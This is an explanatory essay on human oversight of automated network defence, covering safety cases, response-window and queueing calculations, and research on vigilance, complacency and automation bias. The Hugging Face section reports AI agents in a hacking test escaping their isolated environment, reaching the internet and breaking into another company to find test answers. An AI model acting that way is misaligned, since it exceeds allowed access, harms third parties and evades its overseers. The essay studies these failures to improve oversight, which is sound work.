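# Human fallback and oversight when automation works beyond human capacity, as in network defence

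## Safety cases, human fallback and automated network defence

Human fallback means that the design of an automated system relies on a person to restore safety when the automation fails or reaches its limits. For example, an airline pilot takes the controls when the autopilot disconnects, and a driver takes the wheel when a driver-assistance system meets a road it cannot handle. Takeover, the passage of control from the automation to a person, works only if that person can notice the problem, understand it and act in time to prevent harm. For some tasks nobody can do this, because events happen too fast, are too numerous or interact in ways that no one can follow.

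Defending a computer network against a live attack is a leading example of automation working beyond human capacity. Organisations already let software block traffic and disconnect machines without human approval, and some have begun to let it choose among such measures. The usual argument that automation is safe relies on a person being able to step in. Anyone responsible for this software therefore needs to know how much that person can do, and what else could support the argument if they can do very little.

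### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition follows a British defence standard quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which includes a short history of the method. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Under this approach, a regulator sets the goal and leaves the company to show how it meets it.

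A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Habli and colleagues mention a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. One hazard is that the program recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. A small safety case for that hazard might look like this (the details are illustrative):

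- **Claim:** patients with high blood pressure will very rarely receive a vasopressor because of the program.
- **Argument:** the developers penalised such recommendations in training, so the program seldom makes them, and a doctor reads every recommendation before anyone gives the drug.
- **Evidence:** the program's results on the records of past patients, and a trial that counted how often doctors rejected a bad recommendation.

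The doctor is the human supervisor, whom a safety case usually treats as a barrier between the machine's error and the harm. Suppose the program errs in one such case in 100 and doctors catch nine errors in ten. An error then reaches the patient in one case in 1,000. The tenfold reduction in risk that the safety case claims for this safeguard is called the safety credit. If the doctors turn out to approve whatever appears on the screen, the true risk is ten times what the safety case states.

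Habli and colleagues describe human oversight as a central safeguard in partly automated work up to now. They also note that it can weaken even while a person is still at their post, because nobody can see how the AI reached its conclusion or because staff do not feel free to disagree with it. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 drew attention to safety cases that had become paperwork exercises, and sceptics point out that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective. A claim such as "the operator will intervene" is easy to write and can stay in a safety case for years before anyone tests it.

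### Approval, supervision and limit-setting

"Human oversight" covers very different arrangements. Under approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse what it does. Under limit-setting, people decide beforehand what the machine may do and in which conditions, and they review the records afterwards, but take no part during the event.

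Security staff call approval "human-in-the-loop" and supervision "human-on-the-loop". Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos draws this distinction in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*. Limit-setting has no equally settled name. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) write in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that network defence is moving towards this arrangement, in which people approve the design and its constraints in advance but do not authorise individual responses.

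The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, the machine stays idle, which prevents urgent actions as well as mistaken ones. Under supervision, the machine carries on, so the person protects only against errors they spot in time. Under limit-setting, no one is in a position to intervene, so only the limits can keep an error from causing harm. Approval has a further weakness because the approver sees only what the machine proposes. If the machine misses an attack altogether, the approver receives no request.

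One system can combine all of these. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and autonomy only for actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Disconnecting a computer fits both descriptions, since it changes the state of the machine and someone can undo it. Authority limits draw the line by specifying which actions the automation may take without human approval, on which assets and under what conditions.

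### Speed, volume and complexity

The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. When this window is shorter than the time a person needs to respond, hiring more people does not help. A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, but a driver needs about a second to react. In network defence, Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity substation under attack, which software may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop failures from cascading through the grid. Ordinary office networks allow more time, though sometimes not much. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* cites CrowdStrike's 2026 figures, in which the fastest intruder moved beyond the first machine in 27 seconds.

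Security software can produce more alerts, or notices that something looks wrong, than people can check. Pharmaceutical factories have a similar problem. A press can make hundreds of thousands of tablets an hour, and an inspector could judge any one of them correctly but couldn't look at them all. SANS, an institute that trains security staff, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 750 hours to investigate, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. Few organisations of that size employ close to that many analysts, and SANS reports that nearly half of all alerts are not investigated. A factory can inspect a sample of tablets and infer the quality of the batch, but sampling alerts is less reliable because a capable intruder tries to make their activity look like the alerts that people skip.

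Complexity is a different problem, because more time or staff may not solve it. A patient who takes 15 medicines has 105 pairs of drugs that might interact and 455 groups of three, and a pharmacist cannot keep all the combined effects in mind, even with hours to review them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar network scenario in which an AI model finds that a harmless-looking configuration error, an account with more permissions than it needs and a minor software flaw together open a path to the rest of the network. Each would rank low on a list of things to fix. The scenario is an illustration, not a measured result, but the difficulty is real, because people review such flaws one by one and the danger comes from the combination.

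These limits also make one another worse. An alert that would take ten minutes to settle becomes a problem of speed once it has waited three hours in a queue. So a safety case needs to show that an analyst can both judge an alert correctly and reach it, among all the others, while there is still time to act.

### How automated network defence works

A security operations centre is the team and tools that watch an organisation's network and respond to attacks. It can use automation at every stage of this work.

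Automated network defence starts with collecting signals. Machines on the network keep logs of logins, connections and programs started, and a central platform gathers them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes what goes wrong in practice: different products label the same fact differently, clocks are out of sync, and some machines never send their logs. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 directory servers, which control accounts and logins, send their logs, every later stage lacks data on what happens on the other two, and so does anyone who relies on the same screens.

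Detection compares signals with rules, known signs of attack and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Software does most of this work, but people also report problems. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents listed alerts from protection software on individual machines as a trigger for a response, and 77% listed reports from users.

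Someone or something must then judge whether the alert is a real attack. Analysts can spend most of an hour gathering evidence before they reach an opinion, according to Sasha Slankamenac, an AI specialist at the firm Dariel, in an article in IT-Online. Making detection rules less sensitive reduces the false alarms that hide real attacks, but it also lets more attacks go undetected. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that only 30% of practitioners were confident in AI to confirm a real threat without human review, while 37% were confident in it to handle incident response without review. The higher figure for response is odd, because responding well depends on first judging the threat correctly.

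Containment stops an intrusion from spreading. Common measures include isolating a machine, suspending an account and blocking traffic to a malicious site. Once a machine or account is contained, defenders no longer have to act faster than the attacker there, and most of the case for automation rests on containment. Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves very little if the response then waits for someone to approve it.

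During recovery, staff or software remove the intruder's tools, rebuild affected machines from clean copies, check them against a known good state and reconnect them. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts automatic recovery but wants human approval for destructive or irreversible steps, such as rolling back data. There is usually time to get this approval once containment has held.

### Playbooks and agents

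Automation can contain an attack by following a playbook or by choosing a response itself. A playbook is a set of actions that staff have specified in advance for a particular event. For example, a playbook can disconnect a laptop whenever its protection software reports known ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. It disconnects the laptop even when the report is wrong. Automation that only follows playbooks does nothing about an attack for which nobody wrote one. SANS describes such playbooks as mostly deterministic and easily broken by an unexpected input.

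An agent receives the same report and works out what to do. It might look up who was using the laptop, find the same account active on four other machines, and suspend the account as well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) separates such agents from generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish agents from conventional automation by their authority to choose among several actions that people permit, rather than carry out one that people have already chosen. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, proposes an agent that assesses the situation, draws up alternative plans and weighs their risks, but he expects it to fall back on simple condition-action rules when time runs out, which would make it act more like conventional automation.

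A safety case is much harder to make for an agent than for a set of playbooks. An engineer can list every playbook and test what each one does, but can list only the actions an agent is permitted to take, not the circumstances in which it will choose each one. An agent also reads emails, logs and web pages, some of which an attacker may have written to steer it.

Yazdinejad and colleagues, writing in July 2026, treat playbooks as current practice and call fully agentic systems "largely conceptual or early stage". Industry figures on the use of agents vary widely. A 2026 report by the research firm Gartner, as summarised by the vendor Dropzone AI, puts market penetration at 1% to 5% for agents in security operations centres and 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% of the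 534 security and IT leaders polled by the start-up Strike48 had deployed agents, up from 36% in May.

Much of that gap probably comes from the word "agent", which vendors apply to anything from a summarising tool to a system that disconnects machines. It is more useful to ask who carries out the action. In the Strike48 poll, 47% of teams kept people executing or preapproving actions, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% claimed high or full autonomy. Bromiley found that 39% of practitioners named automated incident response as a use of AI, but only 7% of those using AI described their deployment as fully autonomous. Crowley found 79% of respondents using AI or machine-learning tools and 36% with those tools in a defined workflow. These results suggest that AI help with investigation is common and that only a minority of teams let agents choose and execute containment without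 asking, though nobody has measured the size of that minority well. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start agents on lower-risk uses and to extend their autonomy only as confidence grows.

### An invented hospital network

This example uses an invented hospital and invented figures. The hospital's network links 5,000 machines, including office computers, ward workstations, laboratory equipment, bedside monitors and the servers that hold patient records and drug orders. An agent monitors the network around the clock. It can isolate a machine, cutting its network connection but leaving it running, or suspend a user's account. It completes either action within two seconds of an alert. Staff in the security operations centre can see what it has done and reverse it.

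The hospital faces two opposite hazards. The agent may fail to stop an attack from spreading, so that an intruder who starts on a reception computer reaches the records server and encrypts it, and the wards lose test results and medication histories. The agent may also wrongly cut off a vital machine. For example, if a technician moves a large batch of scans to a new archive at three in the morning, the agent may mistake the transfer for theft and isolate the imaging server while a surgeon is waiting for a scan. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that ordinary automated response can fail in the same way, when a badly configured platform mistakes normal behaviour for an attack and disrupts the service.

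Making the agent quicker to act reduces the first danger but increases the second, and Kott likewise weighs the harm an agent may do to a friendly computer against the losses if it does not act. Slankamenac suggests that a business might accept that one or two per cent of an agent's immediate actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. The balance also depends on the machine. A clerk in the hospital's billing office loses part of a morning to such a mistake, but on the server that carries drug orders it could injure a patient before anyone reverses it.

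Requiring a person to agree before the agent isolates anything would prevent many wrongful disconnections, but it would also give a real intruder more time to act while the agent waits for an answer. Wrongful disconnections are also easier to notice than missed intruders. When the agent cuts off a ward workstation, a nurse notices within minutes and calls, whereas nothing changes on the screens when the agent misses an intruder.

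## Whether a person has time to intervene

Let T be the time a person takes to notice the first sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and let W be the response window. Takeover prevents the harm only if T is shorter than W. Both vary from one attack to the next, so a safety case has to state a probability:

P(T < W) ≥ p

The required value of p depends on how much the safety case claims the analyst reduces the risk. For a tenfold reduction, the analyst can fail in at most one case in ten, so p must be at least 0.9. For a hundredfold reduction, it must be at least 0.99. T also includes any delay before the alert appears, because the window is already open during that delay.

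### The test applied to the hospital

Suppose the invented hospital runs unannounced drills and records how long its analysts take when one of them is free to start at once. The median is 18 minutes. The times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values lie fairly close together and a few are much longer, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of responses then take between 11 and 30 minutes, and roughly one in 44 takes longer than 49. The chance of acting within a window of W minutes is

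P(T < W) = Φ(ln(W/18) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three events at the hospital give very different answers:

- The agent wrongly isolates the server that carries drug orders. The wards can work safely from printed sheets for 60 minutes, and the chance that an analyst reconnects the server in that time is about 99%.
- An intruder working by hand needs 20 minutes to get from the reception computer to the records server. The chance of stopping them is about 58%.
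- A self-spreading program makes the same journey in one minute. The chance of stopping it is practically zero.

Although the analysts are equally skilled in all three cases, they are a strong safeguard against the agent's mistake, a poor one against the intruder and none against the self-spreading program. The safety case therefore needs a separate credit for each hazard. The hospital can also calculate the window it needs to claim a given chance of success, which is at least 34 minutes for 90% and 58 minutes for 99%.

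Comparing averages can give a badly wrong answer. The hospital's mean response time is about 20 minutes. Suppose intruders take 29 minutes on average, and their times are also lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 1. The analysts then respond in time in only 49% of cases, even though their average is nine minutes shorter. A few very slow intruders pull the intruders' average up, while half of all intruders need less than 18 minutes.

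### Alerts that wait in a queue

The figures so far assume that an analyst is free when the alert arrives. Suppose the hospital has two analysts on shift. An average alert takes one of them 15 minutes, which is less than a real intrusion takes because most alerts are false alarms that an analyst can close quickly. Alerts arrive at random, the handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and the analysts take alerts in order of arrival. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before anyone opens an alert:

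wait = 15 minutes × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the share of their time that the analysts are busy. Together they can clear eight alerts an hour. At six an hour they are busy 75% of the time, and an alert waits about 19 minutes. At 7.6 an hour they are busy 95% of the time, and it waits about 139 minutes. A 27% increase in alerts has made the wait seven times as long.

Adding this wait to the analysts' own response time changes the chance of acting before the window closes:

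| Response window | Analyst free at once | 6 alerts an hour | 7.6 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 99% | 81% | 29% |
| 20 minutes | 58% | 28% | 7% |
| 1 minute | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

When the analysts have 60 minutes to respond, they fail in about 1 in 125 cases if they are free, but in about 1 in 5 if they are handling six alerts an hour. A hospital that measured response times in drills on quiet afternoons would greatly overstate how much the analysts improve safety during a normal shift.

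An attacker can cause this overload deliberately. One extra alert about every 37 minutes raises the rate from 6 to 7.6 an hour. At that rate, the queue would take days to build up to the 139-minute average, but an attacker can cause delays sooner by sending a burst. Sixteen false alerts at once keep both analysts busy for about two hours, and a real alert that arrives just after them waits that long. The backlog keeps growing as long as alerts arrive at more than eight an hour. An attacker can use a program to trigger false alerts with almost no effort, but each one takes a skilled analyst at the hospital 15 minutes to handle.

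Hiring a third analyst would cut the wait at 7.6 alerts an hour from 139 minutes to about five. The attacker could bring the wait back up to an hour and a half by raising the rate to 11.4 alerts an hour, and the 18-minute response time would stay the same.

Most centres also rank alerts by severity so that analysts can handle the serious ones first. This works if the ranking is right, but an attacker can defeat it by making decoys look serious or the real intrusion look trivial.

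### Measured attack speeds

Security companies publish most of the figures on attack speed, and they sell products and services that promise a faster response. This gives them a reason to lead with the most alarming figures, though those figures may still be accurate.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. In the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was the 27 seconds already mentioned. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that this average was 65% faster than the year before, which puts the 2024 figure at about 48 minutes. It also reports that in one case data began leaving the network within four minutes of entry. The average covers only intruders who got beyond the first machine, because those stopped there have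 no breakout time. It is also a mean, with the weakness described above. A hospital that wants to know P(T < W) needs the whole distribution, or at least the share of intruders who break out within 10, 20 and 60 minutes.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, reports an even shorter time. It found that when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report draws on over 500,000 hours of what Google Cloud describes as investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of those investigations. They are now so quick because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.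 The 22 seconds therefore measure how soon the second group can start work, and the harm comes later.

Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since any of them may be the start of such a hand-off. This is sensible for a single alert, but in a centre whose analysts are already busy 75% of the time, it moves many alerts, most of them harmless, to the front of the queue.

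Defenders used to have some time to install a patch between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. Mandiant now estimates that attackers first exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch is released. Defenders therefore can't count on disclosure to warn them, and their time to respond starts only when an attack produces its first visible sign.

A denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until real users cannot reach it, can leave a person almost no time to intervene. Users lose the service as soon as the traffic fills the connection. If a short flood ends before a person has finished assessing it, they are too late to prevent any of the disruption.

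### Response times in security operations centres

The figures for defenders are less solid because they are mostly targets and estimates. According to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), the industry's standard for a decade was the "1-10-60" rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remove it. The rule is a goal that centres set themselves, and it does not show how many reach it. A centre that met it exactly would understand the intrusion after 11 minutes, well before the 29-minute average, but would not finish removing the intruder until minute 71. Whether it stopped the intruder in time would depend on whether someone isolated the first machine soon after minute 11 or waited for the full clean-up.

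SANS's estimate of ten minutes per alert and Slankamenac's estimate of most of an hour to gather evidence both exclude the time an alert waits in a queue. If Slankamenac's estimate is typical, a centre that relies on a person to judge each alert will usually be too slow to stop an intruder of average speed, even when the analyst starts at once.

Nobody can interrupt a 27-second breakout, but some intruders take an hour, and a person can stop many of those if the alert reaches them promptly. Some security chiefs go further than these measurements support and conclude that people in general are too slow. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, president of security products at Google Cloud, said people are too slow for attacks by AI agents, and that a PayPal executive said the company has already removed people from some high-confidence responses.

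### Delays in the chain of oversight

Safety engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to find where a person might intervene too late. They draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive, then ask how each command could be unsafe, including by coming too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. One unsafe command they found was an order to stop the agent that arrives after it has done something harmful.

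Intervention can come too late even when no component fails. The safety team may correctly see that it must stop the agent but lose time in the company's decision procedure. Or a warning may be raised but sit in a queue, or get lost, before it reaches anyone who can act. A better detector would not fix either problem. A hospital that requires a senior doctor's consent before anyone disconnects ward equipment has built the first delay into its rules, perhaps for good reasons.

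Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay, described in the published material they studied, is short enough for an agent that works quickly. Based on the hospital figures, a 30-minute delay in the alert would cut a free analyst's chance of acting within a 60-minute window from 99% to about 85%, and within a 20-minute window from 58% to zero. The study relies on public documents and has no operational data, so it shows where delays could arise but not how often they do. The researchers recommend that auditors examine the time from alert to intervention, which would provide the missing data.

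A person has time to intervene if the whole response, from the first sign of a problem to the completed action, takes less time than the system needs to cause irreversible harm. Engineers often summarise this by saying that oversight must be faster than the system it oversees, which is too strict if taken literally. A backup program may copy thousands of files a minute, and a person can still supervise it safely if a bad copy does no harm until someone needs it the following week.

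### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test. The timing can be seen from both the attacking and the defending side, which is rare, but nearly all of the evidence comes from the two companies. OpenAI had outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, check its main findings.

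Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the agents' activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, gives the total as roughly 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, when they carried out 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions in the campaign failed, and quotes Hugging Face on how quickly such agents replace a failed attempt with another.

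The intrusion left more time for human intervention than the pace of its individual actions suggests. On the Saturday, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 and administrator rights over several groups of servers by 22:43, nearly three hours later. An analyst with the invented hospital's response times would almost certainly have managed to act in that period, if an alert had reached them and they had understood it.

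According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them and the system did not raise their priority as it should have. The SANS Institute similarly notes that the early probing produced only small signs, each below the level at which staff would look further. The security team cut off the agents' network access on the Monday, about two days after they entered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with linking the signals and flagging the compromise. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it could not rely on this before.

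Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the agents' log in hours rather than the days it would have expected, and describes this as matching the adversary's speed. That comparison is generous, because the intrusion was already over and the analysis could not stop it. The analysis did help with recovery by explaining what had happened and which credentials the company had to replace.

OpenAI had much longer to act. Its technical report, with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives these dates:

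| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test, and the on-call responders advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
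| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. People investigated it and correctly linked it to the test, but judged that the test could go on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' headline is blunter: *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know it existed or why it mattered, which fits the second delay that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

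OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Such safeguards would have helped on the Saturday evening, but they would not have changed the decision of 27 June, when the responders had days to spare but did not understand what they were looking at. A centre that measures only how quickly staff deal with an alert would probably have counted that response as a success. For the response-window test to be accurate, T has to run until someone takes an action that stops the harm.

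### Slow attacks and complex ones

A slow attack leaves time to intervene only if it is detected early enough. Mandiant's median "dwell time", the period an intruder spends in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. An analyst who needs 18 minutes would succeed almost every time if the alert came on the day the intruder entered.

Defenders often get no alert that an intruder is present. Kutscher reports that spies favour devices such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. One tool used on such devices stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder they had no record of how the intrusion began. In 48% of Mandiant's investigations, the organisation did not find the first evidence itself.

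A long attack can leave defenders very little time to respond. Suppose an intruder spends three months in a hospital's network without producing any sign that the hospital's tools can detect, deletes the backups, and then starts encrypting the records server. Defenders can respond only once the encryption begins, and they may have just a few minutes. Better monitoring would give them more time by revealing the earlier steps, but faster analysts would make little difference. Even when a sign appears on a screen, a person who has watched for hours without incident may not notice it.

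Complexity can also prevent a person from intervening, even when they have hours to spare. The SANS Institute describes how Hugging Face's responders had to work through more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' commentary and test code that looked like malware.

The calculation can allow for both problems by multiplying the probabilities that a usable alert appears, that the person understands it correctly, and that they then act in time. Suppose the hospital's tools detect 90% of a certain kind of intrusion, analysts judge 80% of those alerts correctly, and a free analyst has a 99% chance of finishing within the hour. The analysts would then stop about 71% of these intrusions. Giving them unlimited time would raise this only to 72%.

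## Why people miss failures in automation they supervise

The calculation for the invented hospital assumed that analysts judge 80% of alerts correctly. In practice, this share depends on how often the agent fails, what else the analysts have to do and how much practice they still get, so it can fall when the agent improves.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators in chemical plants and similar industries can struggle when automation fails. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave them the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The automation also removes the everyday work that taught operators how the plant behaves, so they are less skilled when they have to take over. By then, something has usually gone wrong, and the work requires more skill than usual.

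Before the hospital used the agent, its analysts might have investigated 20 ordinary infections a week and learned from them which servers exchange data and which staff work at night. Now that the agent handles ordinary infections, the analysts see perhaps two cases a week, both unusual, and they know the network less well when they investigate them.

Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If the computer decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But companies use such computers because they do not trust human judgement to do the job well enough, so she concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

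### Vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), using a plain dial. Its pointer moved one small step each second and occasionally made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Watchers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and about 27% in the last half hour.

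Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. She infers that an automatic alarm has to do this job, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm stops working. "Impossible" is too strong for Mackworth's figures, since tired watchers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals. The loss still matters a great deal to a safety case, because a watcher who misses 27% of failures reduces the risk less than fourfold, compared with almost sevenfold for one who misses 15%.

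People supervising partly automated cars show a similar decline. During a 40-minute simulated drive, they became worse at spotting hazards as time went on, and did worse still when they had more to monitor. They also reported stress and a high workload.

Mackworth's result applies most directly to an analyst supervising an agent that contains attacks on its own, because almost nothing on the screen needs action. An analyst working through a queue of alerts has plenty to do and is more likely to suffer from the alert fatigue described below.

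### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people perform a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share it missed stayed the same for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

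After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, and that the pattern of reliability made no difference. The effect therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention, since people with several tasks check less often on one that appears to be running well.

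Analysts nearly always have other tasks. If the hospital's analysts clear a queue of alerts while a list of the agent's actions scrolls past on another screen, they are like the participants who also had to fly the aircraft. Making them tick off each action might not help much. Industrial plants have long required operators to keep a log to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

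Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the automation. Suppose the hospital's agent makes the wrong decision in one case in 100 and analysts catch 90% of its mistakes, so that one mistake gets through in every 1,000 cases. The vendor then improves the agent so that it errs in only one case in 500, but the analysts relax and catch only half of its mistakes. One mistake still gets through in every 1,000 cases. A safety case based on the new error rate and the old 90% catch rate would understate this as one in 5,000.

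### Automation bias

People with automation bias let a machine's advice replace their own checking. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students fly a simulated flight with instruments they knew were reliable. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about two thirds of cases. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already seen both kinds of error among professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998).

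The hospital's analysts could make either error. If the agent labels the overnight transfer of scans as data theft, an analyst may trust the label, look for evidence that supports it, and leave the imaging server disconnected. If the agent marks an intruder's login as harmless, the analyst may never open the record.

### Situation awareness and skill

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with a computer adviser. Depending on the group, the computer did anything from offering suggestions to making every decision. The researchers then made it fail. People who had left every decision to the computer took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked by hand. They also had less situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen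 next. People who had shared the decisions with the computer were less affected.

Bainbridge explains that an operator who runs a plant by hand remembers the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which are more useful than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, and she reports that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Nobody has shown that security analysts need the same time. If they need nearly as long, an analyst called in overnight would spend most of a 20-minute response window working out what had happened.

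Automation can also hide signs of a failure from the person supervising it. Bainbridge describes control systems that compensate for a fault until it is too large to control. A security agent could similarly mask an intrusion by shutting down the intruder's program every time it restarts. After 40 restarts, the agent's log would show 40 successful shutdowns, and the supervisor could miss the more important fact that someone keeps restarting the program.

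Skill declines over a much longer period. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored for some years may perform like a beginner. Rarely used knowledge also becomes harder to recall. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants by hand, which later operators would have no chance to learn.

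Security teams may face the same problem. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by sorting routine alerts, work that agents are now taking over. A centre's senior staff learned the old way, so it could lose very little in the first few years and discover the loss only when they leave.

### How more automation affects performance after a failure

In these experiments, as a system takes on more of a task, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

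The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and people's results. A rank correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when there is no relationship. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, over 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, over nine experiments, of which five showed a decline. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29 over 11 experiments. These correlations show the direction and consistency of the effect but do not measure its size.

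The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, but the second figure deserves caution because only two of the experiments measured performance after a failure. Network defenders make the same change when they go from using AI only to investigate alerts to letting it also choose containment actions.

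Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. In one of those three, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers and found that more automation made no significant difference to any measure, in routine work or after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model, which predicts that more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator worked by hand or with software that carried out varying amounts of their procedures. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and it improved their situation awareness scores. The researchers concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

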